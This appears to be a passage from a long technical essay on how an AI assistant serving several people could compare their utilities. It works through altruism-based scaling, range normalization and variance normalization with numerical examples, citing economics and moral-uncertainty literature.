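Both accounts give log-odds of 1.5 that Ann picks A and 2 that Bob picks B. In the second, Ann has more at stake, cares more about Bob and chooses more noisily than in the first. The assistant can't tell which account is right by watching Ann and Bob, yet the two lead to different plans.

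Assuming that everyone shares the same noise parameter rules out the second account, in which Ann's and Bob's differ. The same assumption set the scale when people ignored one another. Altruism adds a way to set the scale without that assumption, provided there are at least three people and at least two of them care about the others.

Suppose a third friend, Cara, joins them, and in the first account Bob gives Ann and Cara the same weight, 0.25. If only Ann's rewards double, Bob's weight on Ann falls to 0.125 while his weight on Cara stays at 0.25. An assistant that assumes equal concern for everyone can reject the second account, even if it knows nothing about anyone's noise. Either of the two assumptions fixes the relative scale. Villin and Dimitrakakis adopt both to keep the model simple, and note that equal concern could be relaxed. If someone relaxed it and also let the noise parameters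 vary, the theorem would no longer hold.

### Can the assistant check for equal concern?

People don't care equally about everyone, so if Ann gives up twice as much for Bob as for Cara, Bob may have twice as much at stake, or he may be a closer friend. Ann may also misjudge how much is at stake for each of them, and an assistant that relies on her sacrifices to compare them would repeat her mistake.

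The assistant can detect some favoritism. Let w_AB be the amount of her own reward that Ann will give up for one unit of Bob's, with each person's reward measured on any fixed scale of its own, and define the other rates in the same way. If everyone has equal concern for the others, then

(w_AB / w_AC) × (w_BC / w_BA) × (w_CA / w_CB) = 1.

Each fraction is then the ratio of two people's scales, and the product of the three ratios is 1. If Ann favors Bob two to one and the others have no favorites, the product is 2, so the assistant can detect that the assumption is false.

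But if both Ann and Bob care twice as much about Cara as about each other, perhaps because she is a child, the first fraction halves, the second doubles, and the product is still 1. The assistant then concludes that Cara's wishes are twice as strong as they are. It would make the opposite error in a town where everyone neglects the members of some minority. The assistant would take this neglect as evidence that the minority's wishes are weak, and would neglect them too.

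An assistant that accepts both equal concern and equal noise could compare the scales they imply. If the scales differed, at least one assumption would be wrong. A match would give some support to both, but the scales could also match when both assumptions are false, for example if Cara answered questions twice as consistently as the others and everyone doted on her.

### Ann's generosity is not an exchange rate

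Even if the assistant knew that the first account was right, it shouldn't weigh Ann against Bob the way either of them does. Ann will give up 1 unit of her own reward only if Bob gains at least 5, and Bob will give up 1 unit of his only if Ann gains at least 4. These rates show how generous Ann and Bob are, and an impartial assistant would count a unit for either of them equally.

Assuming that Ann and Bob are equally generous corrects for their selfishness only if the assumption is true. Suppose the assistant observes rates of 0.2 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob, on scales it has chosen separately for each. If Ann's rewards need to be multiplied by c to put them in Bob's units, then her true altruism is 0.2c and Bob's is 0.25/c. Setting these equal gives c² = 1.25, so c is about 1.12. This is below 1.25, so the assistant chooses B. But if Ann is more than 1.25 times as generous as Bob, c is above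 1.25 and A is the better plan. The assistant therefore needs to compare their generosity, which it can't observe separately from their scales.

The assistant also should not add up effective rewards, which include what people want for each other. Suppose ten friends each give Bob's reward a weight of 0.2. His gain of 5 from plan B then adds 5 to the sum through his own reward and 10 through his friends' rewards, for a total of 15. If Ann had no friends, her gain would count only once. Some people would accept this, since the friends do want Bob to be happy, but it makes a person's weight depend on popularity. Negative altruism levels make this worse, because an unpopular person's gains can then lower the sum.

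In the kitchen experiment, Villin and Dimitrakakis avoided this by giving the AI partner the chefs' intrinsic rewards and setting its altruism level themselves. They tried levels from −8 to 8, where 1 gives both chefs' rewards equal weight. None of the chefs had a positive level for the partner to copy.

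## What does range normalization do, and where does it fail?

If no evidence shows how Ann's utilities compare with Bob's, a designer can still lay down a rule. Range normalization rescales each person's utilities so that her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1, and the assistant then adds up the scores. Person i's score for option x is

score = (uᵢ(x) − worst) / (best − worst)

where "worst" and "best" are her lowest and highest utilities for the options under consideration. Her scale and offset cancel. If we multiply all her utilities by ten and add three, the threes disappear from both differences and the tens from the fraction.

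Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 10, so their scores are the original numbers divided by 10. Plan A gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and plan B gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so B wins. B would still win if all of Ann's numbers were doubled. In effect, the rule sets c, the unknown multiplier on Ann's utilities, to Bob's range divided by Ann's. Here c is 1, below the threshold of 1.25.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility with lotteries already lets us put one person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) points out that treating Ann's 1 as equal to Bob's requires a further assumption. The paper traces this idea to Kenneth Arrow, who discussed it critically in 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan, and then to Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and Isbell in 1959. Philosophers often call it the zero-one rule, while economists call it relative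 utilitarianism, as Dhillon and Mertens (1999) do in *Relative Utilitarianism*.

### The axioms of relative utilitarianism

Dhillon and Mertens proved that range normalization is the only rule that meets a certain list of conditions. They assume that everyone's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the social preferences do too. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe how the main axioms relate to an earlier list of Dhillon's. In plain words, they are:

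- Anonymity: if two people swap preferences, the social preferences stay the same.
- Monotonicity: more support for an option does not count against it.
- Independence of redundant options: an option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options. People's views of redundant options don't affect how society ranks the rest.
- Continuity: in a rather intricate technical sense, small changes in people's preferences don't make the social preferences jump.

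The third condition replaces Arrow's much stronger independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens say that they chiefly removed the requirement that social preferences ignore how intense people's preferences are. If preferences are the only evidence, we can tell that Ann's preference for A over B is strong only from how she compares both with other options, so those options have to affect the social ranking of A and B.

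Börgers and Choo use slightly different axioms and a simpler proof, which make it easier to see where the equal weights come from. They begin with Harsanyi's result that social utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, each normalized here to run from 0 to 1. At this stage, a person's weight may depend on everyone's preferences. For example, a planner could protect minorities by giving more weight to people with unusual preferences. A separability axiom excludes this by requiring that the relative weights of Ann and Bob depend only on their own preferences. With three or more people, this implies that each person's weight depends only on her own preferences.

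The condition on redundant options also prevents a planner from giving Ann less weight for having bad taste. It implies that Ann's weight stays the same when a redundant option moves up or down between her best and worst options. A series of such moves can turn any preferences Ann might have into any others, so her weight doesn't depend on what she wants. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal. The full proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

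This seems to produce a comparison between people from assumptions that contain none. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, concludes that if one axiom has to be singled out as the source, it must be anonymity. Dhillon's anonymity axiom applies to preferences, which have no units, whereas the symmetry condition in *The Sign Estimator* applies to utilities. Society must therefore treat Ann's preferences as it would treat the same preferences in Bob, even if she feels everything twice as intensely as he does. Someone who thinks that such a difference in feeling should count has no reason to accept anonymity in this form. Börgers and Choo don't argue that anyone should accept it, and present their axioms only as a possible description of how a planner chooses.

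### Utilities that add up to 1

Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods usually make each person's utilities add up to 1, which they call the unit-sum assumption. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects their reasons. Spreading a total of 1 over the alternatives is like having one vote, and nobody can gain by multiplying all her reported utilities by a thousand. Another reason, which Aziz calls "self-serving", is that researchers like to prove that a voting rule always achieves some fraction of the highest possible sum of utilities, and they have little hope of doing so if utilities can be arbitrarily large.

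With the worst plan at 0, Ann's utilities add up to 28 and Bob's to 25. Dividing each person's utilities by their total gives A a combined score of about 0.56 and B about 0.61, so B wins again. But suppose plan E is a boat trip with three departures, and someone lists each departure as a separate plan, though Ann and Bob don't care which one they take. Ann's total stays at 28, since the trip is worth 0 to her, but Bob's rises to 45, and A now wins by about 0.47 to 0.44. Bob has lost influence because the list contains more copies of something he likes. Range normalization avoids this, since copies don't change anyone's highest or lowest utility.

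Aziz adds a justification that doesn't require the normalized numbers to be comparable. Suppose an outcome achieves 90 percent of the highest possible normalized sum. Then no alternative would still make someone better off and nobody worse off if everyone's utility under it were cut by 10 percent. Rescaling a person's utilities doesn't affect this guarantee, as long as the zero point stays fixed. The guarantee can rule out wasteful plans, but it doesn't help choose between A and B, because both are Pareto optimal.

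### Ranges over policies

In a problem that unfolds over time, the options are policies. Person i's range is the gap in value between the policies that are best and worst for her:

rangeᵢ = max Jᵢ(π) − min Jᵢ(π)

where π runs over all the policies available. The assistant finds the best policy by planning with Rᵢ and the worst by planning with −Rᵢ. It then divides each person's reward function by her range, adds up the results and plans once more. For N people this takes 2N + 1 rounds of planning. Potential shaping doesn't affect the ranges.

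Rescaling the rewards for single steps is easier but gives a different result. Suppose everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and the assistant acts for a hundred steps without discounting. If Ann can get a reward of 1 at every step and Bob can get it only once, her total reward has a range of 100 and his has a range of 1. An assistant that adds up the rewards can then give Ann's wishes up to a hundred times as much weight as Bob's.

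The result also depends on whether the assistant normalizes a series of decisions together or separately. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about one thing on each of ten days. Measured in her own units, Ann has 1 at stake on each of the first nine days and 11 on the last. Bob has 2 at stake every day, measured in his own units. If the assistant normalizes each day separately, whoever gets their way scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the two options tie every day. Breaking the ties with a coin gives each of them 10 on average. If the assistant normalizes over all ten days, each person has a range of 20. The last day is then worth 11/20 to Ann and 2/20 to Bob, and each of the other days is worth 1/20 to Ann and 2/20 to Bob. The assistant therefore gives Ann the last day and Bob the other nine, so she gets 11 and he gets 18, which is more than either gets on average with the coin.

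The ends of the range are hard to learn from behavior because people spend much of their time near their best policy and almost none near their worst. An assistant that watches Bob drive to work learns which route he likes, but it doesn't observe the worst things he could do, such as deliberately crashing the car.

The assistant can learn only a little from Bob's errors about how bad his worst plan is. Suppose Bob has a noise parameter of 0.5, and the assistant lets him choose between plan A, worth 5 to him, and a horrible plan worth −10. He picks the horrible plan about once in 1,800 answers. If it is worth −20, he picks it about once in 270,000. In either case, a thousand answers will probably contain no such choice. But if his best plan is worth 10, his range is 20 in the first case and 30 in the second, so range normalization gives each unit of his utility a third less weight in the second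 case.

Lotteries work better if the assistant can ask about them. Bob would accept plan A instead of a gamble between plan B and the horrible plan if the chance of B was at most 75 percent in the first case, or 83 percent in the second. But the assistant must first think of the worst policy, and Bob must be able to imagine it well enough to answer. If the assistant relies on what Bob does unprompted, the bottom of his range comes mostly from the designer's prior.

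### An option nobody would choose

Let us add the horrible plan to Ann and Bob's list as plan F. It is worth 6 to Ann and −10 to Bob, so both of them prefer A. Ann's range is still 10, but Bob's is now 20:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's score | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bob's score | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.75 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.6 |

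Plan A now wins by 1.75 to 1.6. Nobody's preferences have changed and nobody wants F, yet the assistant switches from Bob's favorite to Ann's. This happens whenever F is worth less than −2.5 to Bob, because his range is then more than 1.25 times hers. Ann has a reason to suggest plans that Bob would hate, and Bob has a reason to claim that A is as bad for him as F, which would lower A's sum to 1 and make B win again. F can have this effect under Dhillon and Mertens's axioms because it isn't redundant, since no lottery over the first five plans is as bad for Bob.

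Economists often say that relative utilitarianism violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) shows that this name covers two requirements. Both concern the menu, which is the set of options the planner can choose from. Menu independence requires that removing options from the menu leave the ranking of the others unchanged. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the paper defines it, requires that people's preferences about options off the menu not affect the ranking.

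An assistant that takes each person's best and worst options from the menu breaks menu independence, as plan F shows, but satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. It could instead take them from a fixed set of all possible options, including those not on today's menu. Then adding F to the menu or removing it changes nothing, but the assistant breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose F is in the fixed set but unavailable today. If Bob decides that F would only be as bad as C, the assistant switches from A to B, although neither he nor Ann has changed their mind about any available plan. Together, the two requirements imply d'Aspremont and Gevers's condition that the ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities for those two. Both versions of range normalization violate this condition.

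Taking the range from the menu also makes the recommendation depend on timing. Suppose F is possible only before noon, and A and B both start at two. In the morning, the assistant recommends A. If it recalculates the ranges after noon, without F, it recommends B. It can avoid reversing by calculating the ranges once and keeping them, but its choice then depends on whether it calculated them before or after noon.

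*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow saw this sensitivity to options that are worse for everyone, and proposes an index that takes each person's best and worst from the Pareto frontier alone. Plan F then has no effect. But Ann and Bob's frontier contains only A, B and the lotteries between them, so each person scores 1 for one plan and 0 for the other, and the plans tie whatever the original numbers were. An option that only one person wants can also still affect the choice between two others. For example, a new plan worth 11 to Ann and −10 to Bob is Pareto optimal because it is her favorite, and adding it makes A win by 1.55 to 1.

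### Unequal stakes

Suppose Ann and Bob share a house, and the assistant decides whether to play music. Music gives Ann an agonizing migraine, while Bob mildly prefers it to silence. With only these two options, range normalization assigns 1 to each person's preferred option and 0 to the other, so music and silence tie. If a third housemate shares Bob's mild preference, the assistant plays the music.

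With two options, range normalization always amounts to majority voting. Dhillon describes her theorem as close to a generalization of Kenneth May's theorem on majority rule. Luce and Raiffa objected that the rule gives a rich person and a poor person equal ranges in gambles over a single dollar. Fleurbaey and Zuber list Sen among the rule's many critics, most of whom object to the assumption that the best and worst options mean the same thing for different people.

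The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we already compare people's desires whenever we interpret what they do. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) reports Ruth Weintraub's related objection from 1998 that interpretation only forces us to assume that everyone's utilities "straddle the same interval". That assumption doesn't tell us how strongly one person wants something compared with another.

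The problem is worst for people who hardly care which option is chosen. If a person is indifferent between all the options, Peitler and Schlag give each option a score of 0 for her, so she has no influence. But an assistant that estimates her utilities from a limited number of noisy answers will find small differences between them by chance. Dividing by her tiny estimated range then gives those errors as much weight as anyone else's preferences.

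### Hausman's argument for the rule

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that some of the rule's critics are not entitled to their objection. He targets the view that a person's well-being is the satisfaction of her preferences, where a preference is satisfied if the world is as she prefers, however she feels about it. On this view, he says, utility is only an index of how high an outcome stands in a person's ranking.

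Hausman argues that the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied is to set the bottom of each person's ranking at 0 and the top at 1. Suppose Ann and Bob each get the outcome they rank lowest. Neither has any preference satisfied, so anyone who insists that Ann's bottom is lower than Bob's must mean that she has less of something else, such as pleasure. The same reasoning applies to the top. The argument doesn't rely on fairness, but it does require each person's utilities to have an upper and a lower limit. Without these limits, every outcome is infinitely far from both ends of the ranking, and Hausman thinks comparison is impossible.

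Hausman's rule uses a person's ranking of everything she has ever conceived, not just the options at hand, so adding plan F to the options wouldn't change Bob's scores if he had already imagined something as bad. But under the rule, strangely, Bob can become better off by imagining something horrible. He scores 0.5 for plan A if plan C is the worst thing he can think of, and 0.75 once he has thought of F.

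Hausman accepts that such results are implausible and blames the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. He argues that we have to compare people's well-being and that the only way to do so on this view is unacceptable, so well-being must be something else. If he is right, a designer who wants to spare Ann her migraine has to count something besides preferences, such as how much the migraine hurts.

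Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that requiring a theory of well-being to permit ethically acceptable comparisons could undermine other plausible theories too.

The main dispute is whether strength is part of a preference. If it is, two people whose preferences are all unsatisfied can still differ in how strongly they hold them, so the bottoms of their utility ranges need not be equal. Hausman rejects this because he thinks an absolute unit of satisfaction would have to measure effects on people's states of mind, which don't matter on the preference view. An assistant can't settle the dispute by watching what people choose.

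### Does the rule give people equal influence?

Many defenders of range normalization don't claim that it measures well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, Isbell and the economist Uzi Segal defended it as fair, on the grounds that society should treat everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad, even if people enjoy them differently. An election gives each person one vote regardless of how much the result matters to them, and a shared assistant could treat its users the same way.

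This aim is reasonable even if it ignores welfare, but the rule doesn't achieve it very well. Equal ranges give people the same maximum effect on the scores, but not necessarily an equal chance of getting their way. Before plan F was added, Bob's scores for A and B were 0.5 apart and Ann's were 0.4 apart. Afterward, Bob's are 0.25 apart and Ann's are still 0.4 apart. Bob still has his full range, but half of it now goes to opposing a plan nobody would choose, so he has half as much say in the choice between A and B, the only decision that was ever in doubt.

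Someone may also accept equal influence for ordinary disagreements but reject it in the migraine case. Elections take place alongside laws that protect people from the majority, but the sum of normalized utilities includes no such protection.

### Does a broad fixed set of options help?

A second reply is that the migraine case looks bad only because the menu is so short. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example from David Pearce in which four of five kindergarten children prefer option x to option y. Each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness and dies under x but is cured under y. If the assistant takes the ranges from the menu, x wins four to one.

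Suppose the fixed set also includes, for each of the first four children, an outcome in which that child dies. One more toy might then be worth a thousandth of each child's range. The first four gain 0.004 in total from x, while the fifth loses almost her whole range, so y has a much higher total. The same method helps Ann, because if agony is near the bottom of everyone's range, her migraine takes up a large part of her range and Bob's taste for music takes up only a small part of his.

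This success depends on a comparison of welfare, since option y is clearly the right choice because we think dying is about equally bad for each child. If one child could suffer far more than the others, equal ranges would hide the difference, just as they hid Ann's migraine on a short menu. So if someone defends the rule as a way to give people equal influence, with no claims about welfare, they can't also use this example to show that it respects what people have at stake.

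Someone also has to choose the set of relevant options. Peitler and Schlag warn that under an earlier proposal, a planner who may decide which options are relevant could justify nearly any decision. They say that their own axioms determine the set. It is the menu in one of their theorems and all possible options in the other. But the theorem that uses all possible options takes the list of them as given, so a designer who applies it to Ann and Bob still has to decide whether that list includes plan F.

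Making the set as broad as possible may not settle the matter, because some quantities have no natural limit. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if people always want more to consume, there is no best outcome to set at 1. Suppose Ann's utility of money is logarithmic, Bob's is linear, and each has $2,000. If the set runs from $1,000 to $10,000, an extra dollar raises Ann's score about twice as much as Bob's. If it runs from $1,000 to $100,000, an extra dollar raises hers about eleven times as much. Fleurbaey and Zuber's own proposal avoids the upper limit by making an extra dollar count equally for everyone at the poverty line, but society must decide where that line is.

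A very broad set also makes everyday differences hard to measure. Ann's scores for A and B differ by the extra chance of the worst outcome, in place of the best, that she would accept to get A instead of B. If the worst outcome is death by torture, Ann might accept four in a million to get A, and Bob five in a million to get B. Few people could estimate their own number to within a factor of ten, but the assistant needs to know which number is larger. The numbers also depend on how much each person dreads the worst outcome. If Bob came to dread it twice as much, he would accept only 2.5 in a million, so the assistant would choose A, and Bob would have less say over how they spend the day because he is more afraid of torture.

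## What does variance normalization do, and where does it fail?

Range normalization uses only the two ends of each person's list of options. Variance normalization uses the whole list. The designer picks a set of options and rescales each person's utilities so that their variance over the set is 1:

score = (uᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ

Here meanᵢ is person i's average utility over the set, and sdᵢ is her standard deviation, the square root of her average squared distance from that mean. Her scale and offset cancel. The assistant then adds up everyone's scores.

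Ann's utilities for the five plans have a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 3.2. Bob's have a mean of 5, and four of them are 5 away from the mean, so their standard deviation is √20, or 4.47. The rule therefore sets c, the multiplier on Ann's utilities, to 4.47/3.2, or 1.40. This is above 1.25, so plan A wins, whereas plan B won under range normalization.

The two rules give different results because one extreme option increases Ann's range proportionally more than her standard deviation. If she liked plan E as much as B, C and D, her range would be 4 and her standard deviation 1.6. Her dislike of E multiplies the range by 2.5 but the standard deviation only by 2. Bob has the same range as Ann, but his standard deviation is larger because four of his five plans are at one end or the other.

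### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the main case for the rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They treat comparing people's utilities and comparing moral theories as formally the same problem, but mostly discuss theories. Their standard is "equal say", which means that theories an agent finds equally probable should have equal influence over the agent's actions.

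They argue that range normalization fails this standard. Suppose Sophie is 99 percent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 percent to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. The absolutist view sorts nearly all options into two groups, so many ordinary choices involve its whole range. Variance normalization gives such a view less weight, and it gives Bob less weight for the same reason.

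Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no position on whether variance normalization shows how utilities really compare or only how a fair procedure should weigh them. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say bears on how the theories really compare. In either case, the objection from unequal stakes applies to variance normalization too. When music and silence are the only options, it gives Ann's migraine and Bob's mild taste for music the same weight.

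### Distance from indifference

One of their two formal arguments is geometric. A person's utilities for n options form a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate per option. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the choice. The distance from a person's point to the nearest point of indifference can therefore measure her influence.

The nearest such point gives every option the person's average utility, so the distance to it is √n times the standard deviation of their utilities. This distance is 7.16 for Ann and 10 for Bob. Making these distances equal is the same as making the variances equal.

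This depends on using ordinary Euclidean distance. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, the rule equalizes people's average distance from their median option, which is 2 for Ann and 4 for Bob, so c is 2. If we use only the largest difference, the rule becomes range normalization, and c is 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that only Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but they don't think this argument is enough by itself.

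### Voting power

Their other argument uses voting theory. Suppose a group is about to choose, and we add a person with a tiny weight p. She can reverse the ranking of two options only if the others are almost evenly split between them. Her chance of doing so is roughly proportional to p × d, where d is the difference between her scores for the two options. If she reverses the ranking, she gains d, so her expected gain from this pair is roughly proportional to d².

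The average of d² over pairs of options drawn at random is twice the variance of her scores, so people have equal expected gains exactly when their variances are equal. If we count only the chance of changing the outcome, and not how much she gains, we have to equalize the average of d instead. Over pairs of different plans, that average is 4 for Ann and 6 for Bob, so c is 1.5.

The proof assumes that, as far as anyone knows, the rest of the group is as likely to be split over one pair of options as over any other. It also assumes that whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are available. Ann and Bob's case fits these assumptions poorly, since the only close contest is between A and B. Much of Ann's variance comes from disliking E, which never has a chance of winning.

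The argument also relies on comparing one person's gains with another's in normalized scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this self-consistent, because the same scores measure the gains and determine the outcome. But measuring each gain as a share of the person's range would instead give weights proportional to range divided by variance. For Ann and Bob, c would then be 1.95.

Variance normalization also discourages lying, in a certain sense, when nobody knows what the others want, a result Armstrong credits to Cotton-Barratt in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The voting argument suggests why. If Ann reports utilities v when her true ones are u, her expected gain from a pair of options x and y is proportional to [v(x) − v(y)][u(x) − u(y)]. Among all reports with the same variance, the total over all pairs is largest when v is proportional to u, so she does best by telling the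 truth. Under range normalization, she would do better to report 1 for every option above her average and 0 for every option below it.

This protection disappears once Ann knows that the contest is between A and B. She can raise the gap between her scores for A and B from 1.25 to 2.5 by reporting 1 for A and 0 for everything else. If Bob does the same for B, his gap also rises to 2.5 and the plans tie.

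### Copies

The variance depends on how many times each option appears on the list. Suppose again that plan E is a boat trip, and someone lists each departure separately. The table shows the effects of this and similar changes.

| List of options | Ann's standard deviation | Bob's standard deviation | c | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five plans | 3.20 | 4.47 | 1.40 | A |
| E listed twice | 3.59 | 4.49 | 1.25 | Tie |
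| E listed three times | 3.70 | 4.40 | 1.19 | B |
| A listed twice | 3.35 | 4.08 | 1.22 | B |
| C and D merged | 3.57 | 4.15 | 1.16 | B |

Each copy of E adds another option at the bottom of Ann's range, which increases her spread and lowers her weight. Bob's spread hardly changes. Copies of E reduced Bob's influence when we made everyone's utilities add up to 1, but they increase it under variance normalization. Listing A, Ann's favorite, twice makes A lose, so Bob can help his own favorite by suggesting A a second time.

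The last row is the most awkward for the rule. Ann values C and D equally, and so does Bob, so the two options are already copies of each other. If C and D are two museums that neither friend can tell apart, A won only because someone listed both.

Of the normalizations that Armstrong compares in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, only range normalization is immune to copies. Merging any options that everyone finds equally good would make variance normalization immune too. But if D were worth 0.01 to Bob instead of 0, it would no longer be an exact copy, and A would win again.

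*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter standard for systems that learn from human feedback. Adding near-copies of existing options should not significantly change the learned reward function. We can meet a similar standard for Ann and Bob by calculating the standard deviations over all the pairs of expected utilities that the plans and lotteries between them can provide. On a graph, these pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at A, B, E and the point shared by C and D. If we weight its area evenly, the standard deviations are 2.05 for Ann and 2.38 for Bob, so c is 1.16 and B wins. Adding exact copies of plans does not change the figure, and adding near-copies barely changes it.

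Resistance to copies doesn't make the measure right. Ann's and Bob's preferences don't show that equal areas deserve equal weight, or that equal entries on a list do. The measure also depends on plans nobody wants. Adding plan F, which is worth 6 to Ann and −10 to Bob, stretches the figure downward, raises c to 2.24 and makes A win.

### Which decisions count?

A designer could normalize each decision separately, using only the options available at the time. The assistant's choices may then form a cycle. With only two options, the majority decides, as it does under range normalization. Suppose Ann prefers x to y and y to z, Bob prefers y to z and z to x, and Cara prefers z to x and x to y. The assistant then chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each by two to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind can produce such cycles.

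They prefer to average the variance over all the decisions that might come up, weighting each by the probability of facing it. They use the decision-maker's probabilities from before any evidence, so that the weights don't shift as the decision-maker learns. They answer the objection that people may start with different probabilities by saying that adding up utilities already requires one shared set.

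This measure has the clearest justification of those so far, because a person's influence depends on which decisions arise. It also handles copies sensibly, since three departures can share the probability of one boat trip. But whose wishes count for more then depends on a forecast. Giving E a probability of one third and each other plan one sixth produces a tie between A and B, just as listing E twice did. If the designer expects boat trips to be more common than that, B wins.

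Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that people will often have little idea how an option compares with all other possible options. They reply that they are describing the correct thing to do, which need not be a usable procedure, but an assistant needs a procedure it can use.

### Policies, trajectories and states

When an assistant acts over time, the designer also has to decide what to take the variance over. One option is to take it over policies drawn from some reference distribution. Potential shaping then doesn't change the variance, just as it doesn't change the range.

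The choice of reference distribution can change the weights greatly. Suppose Ann has 1 unit of utility at stake on each of 100 days and Bob has 10 at stake on the last day only. Their ranges are 100 and 10, so range normalization gives a unit of Ann's utility a tenth of the weight of a unit of Bob's. If the reference distribution is a coin toss each day to decide who gets their way, both have a standard deviation of 5, so variance normalization weights their units equally. If Ann instead gets her way with 99 percent probability on each of the first 99 days, and a coin toss decides only the last day, her standard deviation falls to 1.11. A unit of her utility then gets 4.5 times the weight of a unit of Bob's, because her utility varies less when she almost always gets what she wants.

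Making all policies equally likely brings back the problem of copies. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong asks whether a random policy should pick an option twice as often because its name takes half as much typing, and how to count an option that leads to twenty further choices.

Details that nobody cares about can change the weights. Suppose the assistant makes one choice that matters to Ann if it rains and one that matters equally to Bob if it stays dry, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. Ann's and Bob's utilities then have the same standard deviation over all policies. Now suppose that on rainy days the assistant also notices whether a neighbor's umbrella is red or blue, with both colors equally likely. It can then choose differently for each color, so half of all policies give Ann what she wants for one color but not the other. Her standard deviation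 falls by a factor of √2, and her weight rises by 41 percent. Armstrong considers this a big worry because it means that an assistant can't simply ignore irrelevant variables.

The designer could take the variance over trajectories, the courses of events that actually unfold, which are easy to sample. But that variance also includes the effects of luck. Suppose the weather raises or lowers Ann's utility by 10, with equal probability, whichever plan the assistant chooses. Her standard deviation over trajectories rises from 3.2 to 10.5, c falls to 0.43, and the assistant chooses B. Ann loses influence over the choice of plan because she also cares about something the assistant can't control.

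One could also use single-step rewards, but potential shaping changes these without changing what anyone wants. The method for comparing reward functions in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) avoids this problem. As *STARC* (2023) explains, it first converts each reward function to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions, then divides that form by its size under a chosen distribution of transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this involves evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike the training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

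### Trolley problems in a grid

The designer can also take the variance over the actions available in each state. Ecoffet and Lehman did this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for an agent unsure which moral theory is right. Let Qᵢ(s, m) be the expected total reward under theory i if the agent takes action m in state s and then follows its actual policy. They calculate the variance of Qᵢ over the actions in each state, average it over the states the agent visits, and divide Qᵢ by the square root of that average. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of these scores, weighted by each theory's probability. Shaping doesn't affect the choice, since it changes Qᵢ equally for every action in a state.

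They tested the method in small grid worlds modeled on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit between 1 and 10 people, and the agent can divert it toward one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only those the agent harms. Multiplying deontology's rewards by ten changed the agent's behavior when it added up unnormalized rewards, but not when it used variance normalization. The more people were on the track, the less probable utilitarianism had to be for the agent to divert the trolley. In another version, where the agent could also push a large man onto the track, the method often chose a compromise that neither theory ranked first. A rival method based on bidding for votes almost never did.

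Adding a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, made the agent less willing to divert the trolley, although neither theory favored doomsday. A single decision with X = 5 shows why. Two equally probable theories tie without doomsday, but adding it raises the standard deviation to 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology, so utilitarianism prevails only if its probability exceeds about 89 percent. Ecoffet and Lehman considered removing options that every theory rejects, but even a very improbable third theory that favored doomsday would bring the option back.

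The variance depends on which states the agent visits, so it also depends on what the agent decides. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's examples, two equally probable theories favor different first destinations. The choices available at each theory's preferred destination matter more under that theory, so going there raises its variance and lowers its weight. The other theory then determines the first choice, the agent goes to the other destination, and the weights shift back, so the method never settles on a destination. Choosing by coin toss would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman sketch an algorithm that might learn to do this, but they did not test it.

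These were small demonstrations, with one training run for each variant. Later work on agents unsure between moral theories has tried other approaches. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) replaces the average with a median or a trimmed average, so that an improbable theory can't dominate the decision by assigning enormous values. This assumes that the theories already share a scale, which Ann and Bob lack. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) takes the circumstances of a decision into account when combining theories. For example, utilitarianism assumes that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, which it often can't.

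### Rewards for language models

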